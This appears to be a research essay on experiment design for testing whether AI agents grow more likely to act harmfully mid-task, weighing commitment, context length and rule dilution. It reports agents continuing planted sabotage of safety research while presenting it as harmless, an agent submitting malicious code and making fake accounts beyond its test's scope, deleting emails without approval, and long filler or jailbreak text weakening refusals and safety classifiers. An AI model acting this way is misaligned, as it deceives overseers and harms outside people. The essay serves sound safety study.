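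Models differed widely in how many harmful steps it took to shift them toward unsafe choices. With the consistency sentence in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 4% unsafe choices after no harmful steps to 100% after one. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two. A mixed history also makes the instruction ambiguous, because the strategy to follow could be either the earlier safe conduct or the most recent harmful step. These thresholds may reflect how each model resolves that ambiguity more than how strongly the steps pull on it.

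Several other models often chose unsafe actions even under the neutral prompt, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (76%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (48%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (37%). The history may have contributed, but no arm offers the same choice without a history, so the models might have chosen unsafe actions anyway. The all-safe histories can't serve as that arm because they came with the consistency sentence, which after a safe history amounts to an instruction to act safely. The order of the options also had an effect, since shuffling them cut Gemini's neutral-prompt rate from 76% to 47%.

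The format also limits what the experiment can show about commitment, because the past steps appear as a list in the user's message rather than in the model's own turns, and the model names an action without carrying it out. The rates may also be unstable. Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but about 70% in a second experiment that appears to repeat the same condition. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 22% in the main experiment and 5% in the second.

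"Continue" in RogueHandoff may have some of the same effect as the consistency sentence in *History Anchors*. Both studies tested DeepSeek V4 Flash. In RogueHandoff, it did harm in 85% of the resumed tasks. In *History Anchors*, it chose unsafe actions 37% of the time under the neutral prompt and 93% with the consistency sentence. The scenarios are too different to compare these rates directly, but researchers studying commitment should still choose the final message carefully.

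### Taking over sabotage that nobody requested

Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested whether agents continue harmful actions over longer tasks. They published the study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in April 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company, in scenarios drawn from a set of 297.

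In one test, the agent did a task from start to finish, with opportunities to undermine the research. In the other, it took over a run in which the earlier reasoning and actions had already begun to undermine the research. A separate model wrote these runs, and the researchers cut them off at various points and gave them to the agent as its task history. They then checked whether the agent exposed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

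No model sabotaged the research when it started from the beginning. When the models took over a run with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These rises of at most 7 points include the effects of copying the earlier actions and of having a ready-made plan to follow. Commitment pull could be larger than the total rise only if something else in the history made sabotage less likely. That is possible here, because openly stated intent to sabotage may make a model more cautious.

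The rates in the AISI study are far below the 40–95% in RogueHandoff. The studies use different models, and the harmful goal also comes from a different source. A user asks for the harm in RogueHandoff, while the assigned task in the AISI study is legitimate research and the sabotage comes from the earlier reasoning and actions. The AISI study is therefore the better guide to the effect of harmful steps when no one has requested harm, at least for these four models.

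A planted history can test commitment only if the model mistakes it for its own. Kirk and colleagues found that "prefill awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it did not generate the earlier content, was low in all four models, which supports using scripted histories in these experiments. But a model may fail to notice that a step was planted and still not be influenced by having supposedly taken it.

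According to AISI, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Opus 4.7, which never continued the sabotage, showed noticeably more unprompted awareness of being evaluated, so its 0% rate may partly reflect caution during a test.

Mythos Preview seemed to notice that it was continuing sabotage. In the cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, 65% of the time it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5–8% of such cases. AISI doesn't know the cause. Mythos Preview may have copied the secrecy of the planted run, but the other models took over the same kind of run and hid sabotage much less often.

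### Histories made of harmless work

In *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark by Bisconti and colleagues, agents begin with ordinary office work. Across nine models, they made an unsafe change in 44.4% of scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%.

These figures don't establish that agents act harmfully more often mid-task, because the benchmark never presents the same risky request without the turns before it. Each of its 157 chains of user requests ran once per model, with the risky request at its assigned place. Some chains open with a risky request, but they contain different requests, so they can't serve as a comparison.

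The effect of timing also varied between models. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 72% of the chains that build up slowly, compared with 23.1% of all scored cases. Devstral 2512, by contrast, made it in 100% of the chains where the risky request comes early, compared with 50.6% overall. Subject matter could explain either result. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in every loss-of-control chain, where a request weakens oversight of an AI system, so its rate would be high for any timing that had many such chains.

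The scoring leaves some uncertainty too, because cases the judge couldn't decide count as no harm. Devstral had 66 such cases out of 156, and its harm rate would be 93% instead of 51% if they were all harmful. An agent can also get a low rate by doing little. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness, its unsafe rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the share of harmless requests on which it changed a file fell from 91.9% to 6.4%.

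The missing fresh arm would be fairly easy to add. The software already saves the workspace before every turn, so a researcher could restore the copy from just before the risky request and send the request to an agent with no history. The harness normally gives the agent a running record of the files it has read and changed, so the fresh agent would need those facts in a neutral summary.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, come closer to a matched pair by freezing the same authorised work at two points. In one of their 192 tasks, a clerk's agent prepares a document about two aircraft defects. The user also asks it to mark one defect as deferred before the required signed page has arrived, which the rules forbid. At the first point, the agent has read the policy and the records, and by the second it has also created the draft document. It has not carried out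 the forbidden request at either point.

The study is mainly about jailbreaks, which are texts meant to defeat a model's safety training, but half of its runs replace the jailbreak with neutral filler. Those are the relevant runs here. From each frozen point, the agent continued once after a neutral reminder about the remaining work and once after a reminder to check for harm and permissions. Wang and colleagues label a case "persistent unsafe" if the agent carried out the forbidden action both times. Without the jailbreak text, the counts were:

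| Model | Before the draft | After the draft | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 of 190 (18%) | 100 of 190 (53%) | +35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 152 of 190 (80%) | 189 of 190 (99%) | +19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7 of 192 (4%) | 10 of 192 (5%) | +2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 of 192 (1%) | 4 of 192 (2%) | +2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14 of 192 (7%) | 9 of 192 (5%) | −3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 37 of 190 (19%) | 31 of 190 (16%) | −3 |
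| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 190 (6%) | 0 of 190 (0%) | −6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4 of 190 (2%) | 3 of 190 (2%) | −1 |

Wang and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive and say that measuring their uncertainty would take an analysis paired by task. Because both columns cover the same tasks, though, the totals are enough to judge a few cases. The rises for the two smaller Qwen models are too large to be chance, no matter how the individual tasks pair up. Llama's fall is also unlikely to be chance, since all 12 harmful cases disappeared and no new ones appeared. But Llama completed only 4% of the harmless versions of the tasks after the neutral reminder, so the fall is weak evidence about its caution. The other five changes could easily be noise.

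Of the results here, those for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B come closest to showing that harmless work makes a later harmful step more likely, but they don't establish commitment pull. The forbidden request is in the user's message from the start, so the experiment compares two mid-task arms and shows only what changes once a draft exists. The software also replays the earlier steps from a script, so the model did not choose them.

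Agents may take the forbidden action more often after the draft simply because it is due sooner. In the aircraft task, the user wants the defect marked before the document goes out, and a finished draft will go out soon. The harmless versions of the tasks could test this, because they replace the forbidden request with an authorised one. If agents also carried out the authorised request more often after the draft, timing would probably account for much of the rise.

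The outcome measure is also hard to interpret because it combines willingness to do harm with resistance to a warning. Qwen3.5-9B acted harmfully in 58% of all its runs on the risky tasks after the neutral reminder and 34% after the safety reminder. An increase in persistent cases after the draft could mean that the agent was more willing to do harm, that the safety reminder worked less well, or both. There is some evidence that the reminder worked less well. Without the jailbreak text, the number of cases in which only the safety reminder led to legitimate completion fell from 47 before the draft to 16 after it.

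Wang and colleagues also describe a "late-commit pattern", where "late" refers to the last layers a model uses to compute a single token, not to time in the task. They copied a model's internal activity, layer by layer, from a run with the safety reminder into a run with the neutral one. The copied activity changed the predicted next token most at about 96–98% of the network's depth.

### Asking a model about an attack it carries out

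An incident at AISI in July 2026 involved no planted history. Claude Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

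Repeated opportunities alone could explain the 9 runs, so they don't show that Mythos 5 became more willing to attack as the task went on. With 100 independent opportunities per run, a constant 0.23% or so chance of attacking at each one would be enough to produce them.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to study why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other providers behaved similarly.

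Ignorance of the harm is therefore a poor explanation, at least in those situations. The agent may have invested in the attack and then found reasons to continue. But from the first step its goal was to retrieve the data, which would give it a motive to explain the harm away even with no earlier work behind it. A direct question also draws attention to the harm and calls for a judgement, whereas the agent in the test has to act and can gain by attacking. Answers and actions can differ even within a single turn, as Cartagena and Teixeira's patient-data example shows. A proper fresh arm would give an agent with no history the same network, obstacle and opportunity to attack.

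## Does a longer context alone change refusal?

A longer context can change how often a model refuses even when the agent has taken no steps. In the most direct test on agents, Hadeliya and colleagues padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of text. As the text grew, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks.

Most comparisons of short and long runs can't isolate this effect, because length grows along with everything else, as it does in the benchmark by Asif and colleagues. A length control removes the agent's earlier steps, puts padding of the same length in their place, and keeps the final request. If $P_{\text{pad}}$ is the harmful-action rate with padding, the raw rise splits into three parts:

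$$P_{\text{mid}} - P_{\text{fresh}} = (P_{\text{mid}} - P_{\text{other}}) + (P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{pad}}) + (P_{\text{pad}} - P_{\text{fresh}}).$$

The invented rates for the permissions task were 10% fresh, 35% after another administrator's steps and 40% mid-task. Suppose the rate with padding is 15%. Length would then account for 5 of the 30 points between fresh and mid-task, and commitment pull for another 5. The remaining 20 would come from other content in the earlier steps, such as facts about the folders or a visible run of granted permissions.

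Both the padded arm and the fresh arm should include the neutral summary of the earlier work, so that missing facts don't hide an effect of length on refusal. The padding should also go in a user message or a document, because the agent would appear to have written it if it were under the assistant label.

### Choosing the padding

No padding adds length and nothing else.

| Padding | Advantage | What it adds besides length |
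|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | exact length, no topic | text unlike normal input, which may confuse the model or look like an attack |
| Unrelated prose | reads normally | an abrupt change of subject |
| Topic-related prose | keeps the subject the same | facts or warnings that bear on the decision |
| Unrelated tool logs | closest to a real history in format | records of completed actions, which the agent may copy |

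For the permissions task, an article on medical confidentiality would remind the agent why the letters are private, and logs from another company's permissions job would show it one grant after another. Logs from a different kind of job, such as weather measurements, would avoid both problems.

The type of filler can substantially affect how often safety classifiers detect unsafe text. *LongGuard* tests this by embedding the same 800 passages, some safe and some unsafe, in different kinds of filler. At 32,000 words, six classifiers caught 27% of the unsafe passages in ordinary chat conversations and 49% in computer code. In a larger test with encyclopedia text, detection rates were about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the passage than when it consisted of random articles.

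Blank padding can hurt performance more than text padding does. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. Accuracy fell even when the filler was whitespace, or when they masked it so that the model couldn't attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 21 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

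In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) ran the same kind of test with the filler left visible. Small models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found it at least 96% of the time. When a mask hid the same filler, accuracy fell to about 50%. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that the model uses to order its input, and such gaps don't occur in training. Whitespace filler also lowered accuracy. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, the same model scored 36.0% on MMLU with whitespace and 57.5% with neutral text, compared with 59.1% without filler.

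In Liu's experiments, accuracy fell most when the filler was made of statements that looked like the one the model needed, some of which gave a different code for the same item. Accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%, at lengths where neutral text barely lowered it. This is another reason to avoid using logs from a similar job as filler, since a hundred lines about other groups' access rights could make the relevant line hard to find. But these experiments tested whether models could find and use facts, mostly with small models, and filler may affect refusal differently.

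The padding should have as many tokens as the removed steps, counted with the tested model's tokenizer. Matching the word count isn't enough, because folder paths, dates and account numbers usually take more tokens per word than prose. Suppose the four permissions steps contain 2,000 words and 6,000 tokens. Two thousand words from a novel might come to about 2,700 tokens, so the padding would be less than half the intended length.

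Formatting and the choice of model also change the token count. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found that the same facts took 22% to 37% more tokens in other formats than in plain text. The true counts were 1.1 to 1.6 times his estimates, depending on the provider. *LongGuard* matches lengths in words. Hadeliya and colleagues drew their random tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer and adjusted the count only for DeepSeek, so their 200,000 tokens may be a different number for Grok.

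### Refusal in padded agent tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. They chose its easiest version, which names the first tool and gives detailed instructions, so that the tasks would rarely be too hard. In the results below, random tokens follow the task description.

| Model | Context window | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
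|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. Hadeliya and colleagues give the final rate as about 10% in their summary, but in their results they describe it as half the original 80%, which would be 40%.

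Grok refused less often as the context grew, but it didn't do more harm. Its harm score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell too, so Grok probably lost the ability to do the tasks rather than becoming safer. A harmful-action rate would also fall if an agent lost that ability, so the padded arm needs its own matched set of harmless tasks.

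For GPT-4.1-nano, a rough calculation can separate the two effects. Its harm score fell to about a third of its original value. If its ability on harmful tasks halved, as it did on harmless ones, and the share of runs without a refusal fell from 95% to 60%, the score should fall to

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.32$$

of its original value, which is close to what happened. Lost ability and extra refusals could therefore explain the whole fall, with lost ability contributing slightly more. The estimate is crude because a run that ends in refusal can still earn credit for completed steps, and because the harmless score may itself include some refusals.

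The extra refusals may not reflect caution either. Eliav asked models harmless factual questions about a long invented text. As the text approached each model's length limit, outright refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. DeepSeek's jump near its limit looks similar. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in their study, and they couldn't separate the models' behaviour from filters run by the providers. Measuring refusals on the benign twin at the same length would show how much of a rise is specific to harmful requests.

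These results are a poor match for a mid-task run because of where the padding was placed. The tests put up to 200,000 tokens between the harmful request and the agent's first response, whereas in the permissions task the request to open the medical letters comes last, right before the decision. When the padding came before the task instead, the harm scores of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok fell more slowly, so refusal may have shifted less too.

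Most of the agents' refusals came immediately, but with longer padding, a larger share came after at least one tool call, especially for Grok.

### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

If length itself weakens refusal, the content of the added text should matter little. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in chat models by placing up to 128,000 tokens of text before a harmful question. Some contexts contained harmful exchanges, others harmless exchanges or meaningless text. In the Llama models, the harmless and meaningless contexts weakened refusal about as much as the harmful ones, and sometimes more. Kim and colleagues concluded that length is the main factor.

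This is also evidence against pattern copying, at least in those models, because meaningless text contains no harmful behaviour to copy. But safety training may have changed which patterns the models follow. Harmful filler did more damage than harmless filler in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not yet had instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests.

The experiment doesn't isolate length, however, because the main runs also included an instruction meant to undermine the models' safety training. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, and the weakness appeared mainly near the maximum length. Length may therefore have made the adversarial instruction more effective without doing much on its own. The experiment also used 50 questions that models had refused without filler, so it was better suited to detecting decreases in refusal than increases.

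### Length and dilution

Padding a context with harmless text makes it longer and also dilutes any unsafe content. *LongGuard* separates these effects with two sets of texts, ranging from 250 to 32,000 words. In the first set, a single unsafe passage sits in a growing amount of harmless text, so length and dilution increase together. In the second, the unsafe passage repeats until it fills the whole text, so only length increases.

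Across 15 safety classifiers, detection of the single passage fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, a loss of 51 points. With repetition, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points. Length and dilution both grew in the first case, but only length grew in the second, which suggests that dilution caused most of the 51-point loss. This split is approximate, because each repetition gives the classifier another chance to detect the danger and may offset some of the effect of length. The classifiers also differed widely. WildGuard's detection of the single passage fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

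An agent's errors may differ from a classifier's because an agent has to choose an action, not just label text. The classifiers mostly erred by calling unsafe text safe. An agent that loses track of the danger might do harm, but it might also stall or refuse everything, as some models did when their context was padded.

The same kind of repetition could be used with agents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) describes a simpler version for agents that work with both images and text. These agents refused less reliably as more tool results came between the user's unsafe request and the final answer. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced the failures.

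That insertion makes the context slightly longer, so length alone can't explain why it helps. But the experiment doesn't fully establish dilution as the explanation, because repeating a request also moves it closer to the decision and prompts the model to judge it again. Nor does the experiment settle whether a system prompt's rules lose influence in the same way.

### Length and the number of steps

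A longer task usually has more steps as well as more text. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two by testing nine models on tasks such as updating account balances through a series of operations. Mittal varied the horizon (the number of steps that depend on one another) from 2 to 32, presented the same operations in three ways at each horizon, and measured how the log-odds of success changed with each doubling.

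| Regime | What the model receives | Slope per doubling | Change in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | one operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | −36% |
| Compressed | one operation per turn, with a shortened history | −0.69 | −50% |
| Padded | all operations in a single turn | −0.40 | −33% |

For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at two steps (odds of 4 to 1) would succeed about 41% of the time at 32 steps, four doublings later, under the natural slope and about 20% under the compressed slope.

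Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, since the decline was steeper with a shorter context. The conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't test length by itself. The compressed regime shortens the context by dropping some of the agent's earlier work, which the agent may need for later steps. The padded regime only removes the separate turns and, despite its name, contains no filler. Testing length would take a fourth regime that adds neutral text while keeping the steps and the full history.

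The padded result is still relevant to commitment because the model has no earlier turns of its own in that regime. Its task success nevertheless declined at nearly the same rate as in the natural regime, from a lower starting point. The decline therefore doesn't seem to depend on a history of the agent's own steps.

The slopes are a poor guide to refusal because a long task can fail at any step, so even a constant error rate produces a steep decline. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 32 steps without an error only about 19% of the time. Refusing to open the medical letters takes one good decision, so errors don't compound in the same way. Accuracy per step did fall within Mittal's long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, but an early mistake in these tasks often makes later answers wrong too.

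Other evidence suggests that length isn't the main reason long runs break down. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that collapsed into unproductive loops, with no clear connection to how full the context window was. This evidence is only correlational, and it again concerns competence rather than refusal.

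Shortening the mid-task history to match the fresh one avoids padding, but the agent may lose information it needs, as Mittal's compressed regime shows. Compression can also weaken refusal directly. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmful prompts when an encoder, a component that turns text into a more compact internal form, compressed the input. An experiment that shortens the history therefore needs a control for the effect of shortening.

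### Interpreting a length control

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) give a small example of how much the baseline can matter. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 research questions and split each comparison into three branches after the third step. One branch continued with no added text, one received an instruction to commit to a strategy and keep to it, and one received neutral filler of the same token length. They then measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, using the standard deviation divided by the mean.

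The variation was 0.112 with no added text, 0.132 with filler and 0.095 with the commitment instruction. The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with filler, a clear difference, but by only 15% compared with no added text, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Part of the apparent effect may come from the filler, which seems to have made the agent slightly less consistent, although that difference wasn't significant either. An experiment on commitment pull should therefore report both the unpadded and padded fresh arms.

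The filler also matched the commitment instruction only in token count. It told the agent to carry on as usual and take its time, while the commitment instruction was a firm order, so the two differed in tone and content. The experiment measured how consistently the agent answered questions and included no harmful action to refuse. It also tested being told to commit, which isn't the same as having taken earlier steps.

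If an agent does harm no more often in the padded arm than in the fresh arm, length alone doesn't explain a mid-task rise in harm, at least for that model, length and kind of padding. Length could still matter in combination with the agent's steps. If the agent does harm as often in the padded arm as it does mid-task, the comparison gives no reason to invoke commitment pull, although the experiment should also test a second kind of padding to check that the first didn't just confuse the agent.

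The third possibility is that padding makes harmful actions less common, so the raw comparison would understate the effect of the earlier steps. Suppose a model takes the harmful action 10% of the time in a fresh context, 4% with padding and 12% mid-task. The raw rise is 2 points, but the earlier steps and whatever accompanied them added 8 points compared with padding alone. GPT-4.1-nano could plausibly show this pattern, since padding made it refuse more often and complete tasks less often.

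Matching the length of the context exactly still doesn't test whether refusal depends on the facts in the history, the visible pattern of actions, or who wrote it. Replacing only the agent's replies with text of equal length, while keeping the tool results, would further narrow the possible explanations.

Length is probably a minor concern for short histories. Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens of padding, and GPT-4.1-nano's rose noticeably only after 10,000 to 50,000. The three tool calls in a RogueHandoff-20 history are probably shorter than that, although Kim and colleagues saw refusal shift at much smaller lengths when an adversarial instruction was present. A coding agent's history could easily exceed all these lengths after hundreds of tool calls, so a study of such runs needs the padded arm.

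## Has the agent lost sight of its instructions or of earlier facts?

Agents lose sight of rules and facts they have already read, and this can cause harm mid-task even without commitment. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 12.4% of long runs when the rule appeared only in the earlier history, and in 1.0% when the user restated it with the current task. A study of agents that work from screenshots found that they often failed to act on facts from earlier screens, although some of those facts were no longer in the context.

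An agent may behave the same way whether a rule is still in its context but has less influence (instruction dilution) or has been deleted from the context. An experiment therefore has to record exactly what the model received when it made the decision.

### Attention to the system prompt

A language model computes each new token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones. The weights, called attention, add up to 1, and each of the model's many attention heads computes its own set. If the system prompt has $P$ tokens, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that a head puts on token $i$ when the context holds $t$ tokens, the system prompt's share is

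$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\alpha_{t,i}.$$

If the head spread its attention evenly, every weight would be $1/t$ and the share would be $P/t$. If the system prompt in the permissions task had 500 tokens, it would then receive 50% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, 10% at 5,000 and 1% at 50,000.

The attention-decay account, in which a model drifts from its instructions as its attention to them fades, goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an order to reply in French. At each round they swapped in a test question, and a program scored whether the answer followed the system prompt. In 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to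 follow the other chatbot's.

They then tracked attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, but fell sharply from one turn to the next. It would have declined smoothly if the model had attended equally to every token. If agents behave the same way, tool results may reduce attention to the system prompt more than the agent's own messages do.

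Li and colleagues caution that this shows "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. They also changed the weights directly to give the system prompt more attention, and the chatbot followed it better but did somewhat worse on general knowledge questions. That supports a causal role for attention, but extra attention might help a model follow any instruction, including one that hadn't lost attention.

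Xiang agrees that dilution causes the forgetting but finds attention weights a misleading measure of it. Later tokens can absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, and the weights on the prompt itself don't capture this. Other tokens, often the first one, receive a lot of attention but carry no information specific to the prompt.

Xiang's own measure compares a model's internal states after two different prompts followed by identical text. The difference between the states shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is now the number of tokens since the prompt. In the deeper layers of trained models, $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7, so when $t$ grows tenfold, the difference falls to between 20% and 28% of its earlier size.

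To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang increased the model's attention to the prompt just enough to offset the decline expected if attention were spread evenly over the text. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, this cut $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.25. With the lower value, ten times as much text would leave 56% of the difference instead of 22%. A placebo, which gave the same boost to a stretch of text after the prompt, cut $\alpha$ only to 0.53. The boost to the prompt made the model 16% worse at predicting text, and the placebo made it 10% worse. A stronger version, fitted to each attention head, stopped the decay completely but more than doubled perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

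The compensation also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was told to answer only in French, 31% of its long outputs stayed entirely in French, and a mild boost raised this to 94%. In a slightly larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text, so the benefit may come from extra attention in general. As a side effect, the share of that model's outputs that drifted into talking about the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. All these models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved a harmful action.

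Dilution and the agent's own steps may also work together. As a prompt's direct influence fades, the next token depends more on the text written since. In Xiang's free-running outputs, for example, the prompt's language persists mainly because each new token follows text already in that language. If the rule about personnel records has faded by the fifth step of the permissions task, the four earlier steps could have more influence. The rise in harm might then depend on both the faded rule and the visible steps.

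### Restating the rule before the decision

An experimenter can change the rule or the history and observe what the agent does, without measuring attention. The gap in harmful-action rates between the mid-task and fresh arms should differ depending on whether dilution or commitment pull causes it.

| Change to the experiment | If dilution causes the gap | If commitment pull causes it |
|---|---|---|
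| Restate the rule just before the decision in both arms | gap shrinks | gap stays |
| Remove the rule from both arms | gap shrinks | gap stays |
| Replace the agent's steps with neutral text of equal length | gap stays | gap disappears |
| Keep the agent's steps but cut unneeded text from tool results | gap shrinks | gap stays |

Restating a rule also adds emphasis, so the fresh arm needs the same restatement. Suppose the agent exposes the medical letters in 10% of fresh runs and 40% of mid-task runs, a gap of 30 points. Restating the rule in both arms lowers these rates to 2% and 15%, a gap of 13 points. The restatement has therefore removed 17 points of the gap, although the drop in the mid-task rate alone would suggest that dilution explains 25. The remaining 13 points could come from commitment pull or from any other cause that the experiment hasn't controlled.

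Emphasizing an instruction can by itself make a model much more likely to follow it. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), changing the prompt format to make a formatting rule more prominent raised compliance by 13 to 21 percentage points when the model also had a long text to work on.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* runs each of its 103 scenarios in the necessary four arms, using a short and a long version with the rule either restated in the current task or left in the earlier history. No scenario involves a malicious user or any other attacker. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, and the agent complies. After some unrelated work, the user asks it to resume, and it deletes emails without asking. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

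| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

For most of the models, a long context and a missing restatement each had little effect alone, but together they raised the rate by 7 points or more, which fits dilution well. Commitment explains the inbox example poorly, because the agent had earlier asked for approval, and consistency would mean asking again. The design can't fully rule out emphasis, because the short-context rates were already so low that a restatement could barely reduce them.

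Uniform attention can't explain why restating a rule works so well, because repeating a 20-token rule in a 50,000-token context would only raise its share of attention from 0.04% to 0.08%. Position, emphasis or both must matter. To help separate the two, an experiment can move the rule instead of repeating it, so that it appears once in every arm, either at the start or just before the decision. The wording and role label should stay the same, because moving a rule from the system prompt to a user message also changes its priority as an instruction.

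The type of rule may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In Gamage's long debugging sessions, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it always included a required incident number. If models generally follow prohibitions less reliably than requirements in long sessions, that would be worrying for safety, since most safety rules are prohibitions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, however, compliance with bans on commas or certain words stayed at or near 100%, and models most often broke rules about formatting or how to end a response.

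Gamage attributes the difference to diluted attention but did not measure attention. Copying could explain part of it, because every earlier reply with the incident number gives the model an example to repeat, while a ban leaves nothing to copy. In the two models also tested with padding, the content of the added tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect, so the added length was not the main cause.

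### Deleting, recalling and competing with the rule

*The Missing Boundary* describes a case in which an operator asks an agent to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release, but not to carry it out. In two runs, the agent inspects the release and then runs a check that fails. By the third step, the prohibition has been deleted from one run, and the runs diverge. Because the agent took the same earlier steps in both runs, commitment to those steps can't explain the divergence. This is one illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often losing an instruction has this effect.

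Asking the model to recall the rule is a weaker test. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas from a brief over several turns. They restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy but still broke some of its constraints. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes the same point about long dialogues, where a model may be able to repeat a constraint that no longer controls its output.

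A model that can't recall the rule has lost track of it, unless the recall test failed for a trivial reason. Gemini Pro appeared to restate the brief with only 81.2% accuracy, but most of its answers had hit a length limit, and with a higher limit it scored 100%. Correct recall shows that the rule is still available, but it isn't evidence of commitment. Dilution remains possible, because the question itself directs the model back to the rule.

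Competing instructions can weaken a rule even when the model has no earlier turns in its context. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. When instructed to reason through the situation and the goal first, the model was right in all 20 trials. When the same instruction was inside a job-interview assistant's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

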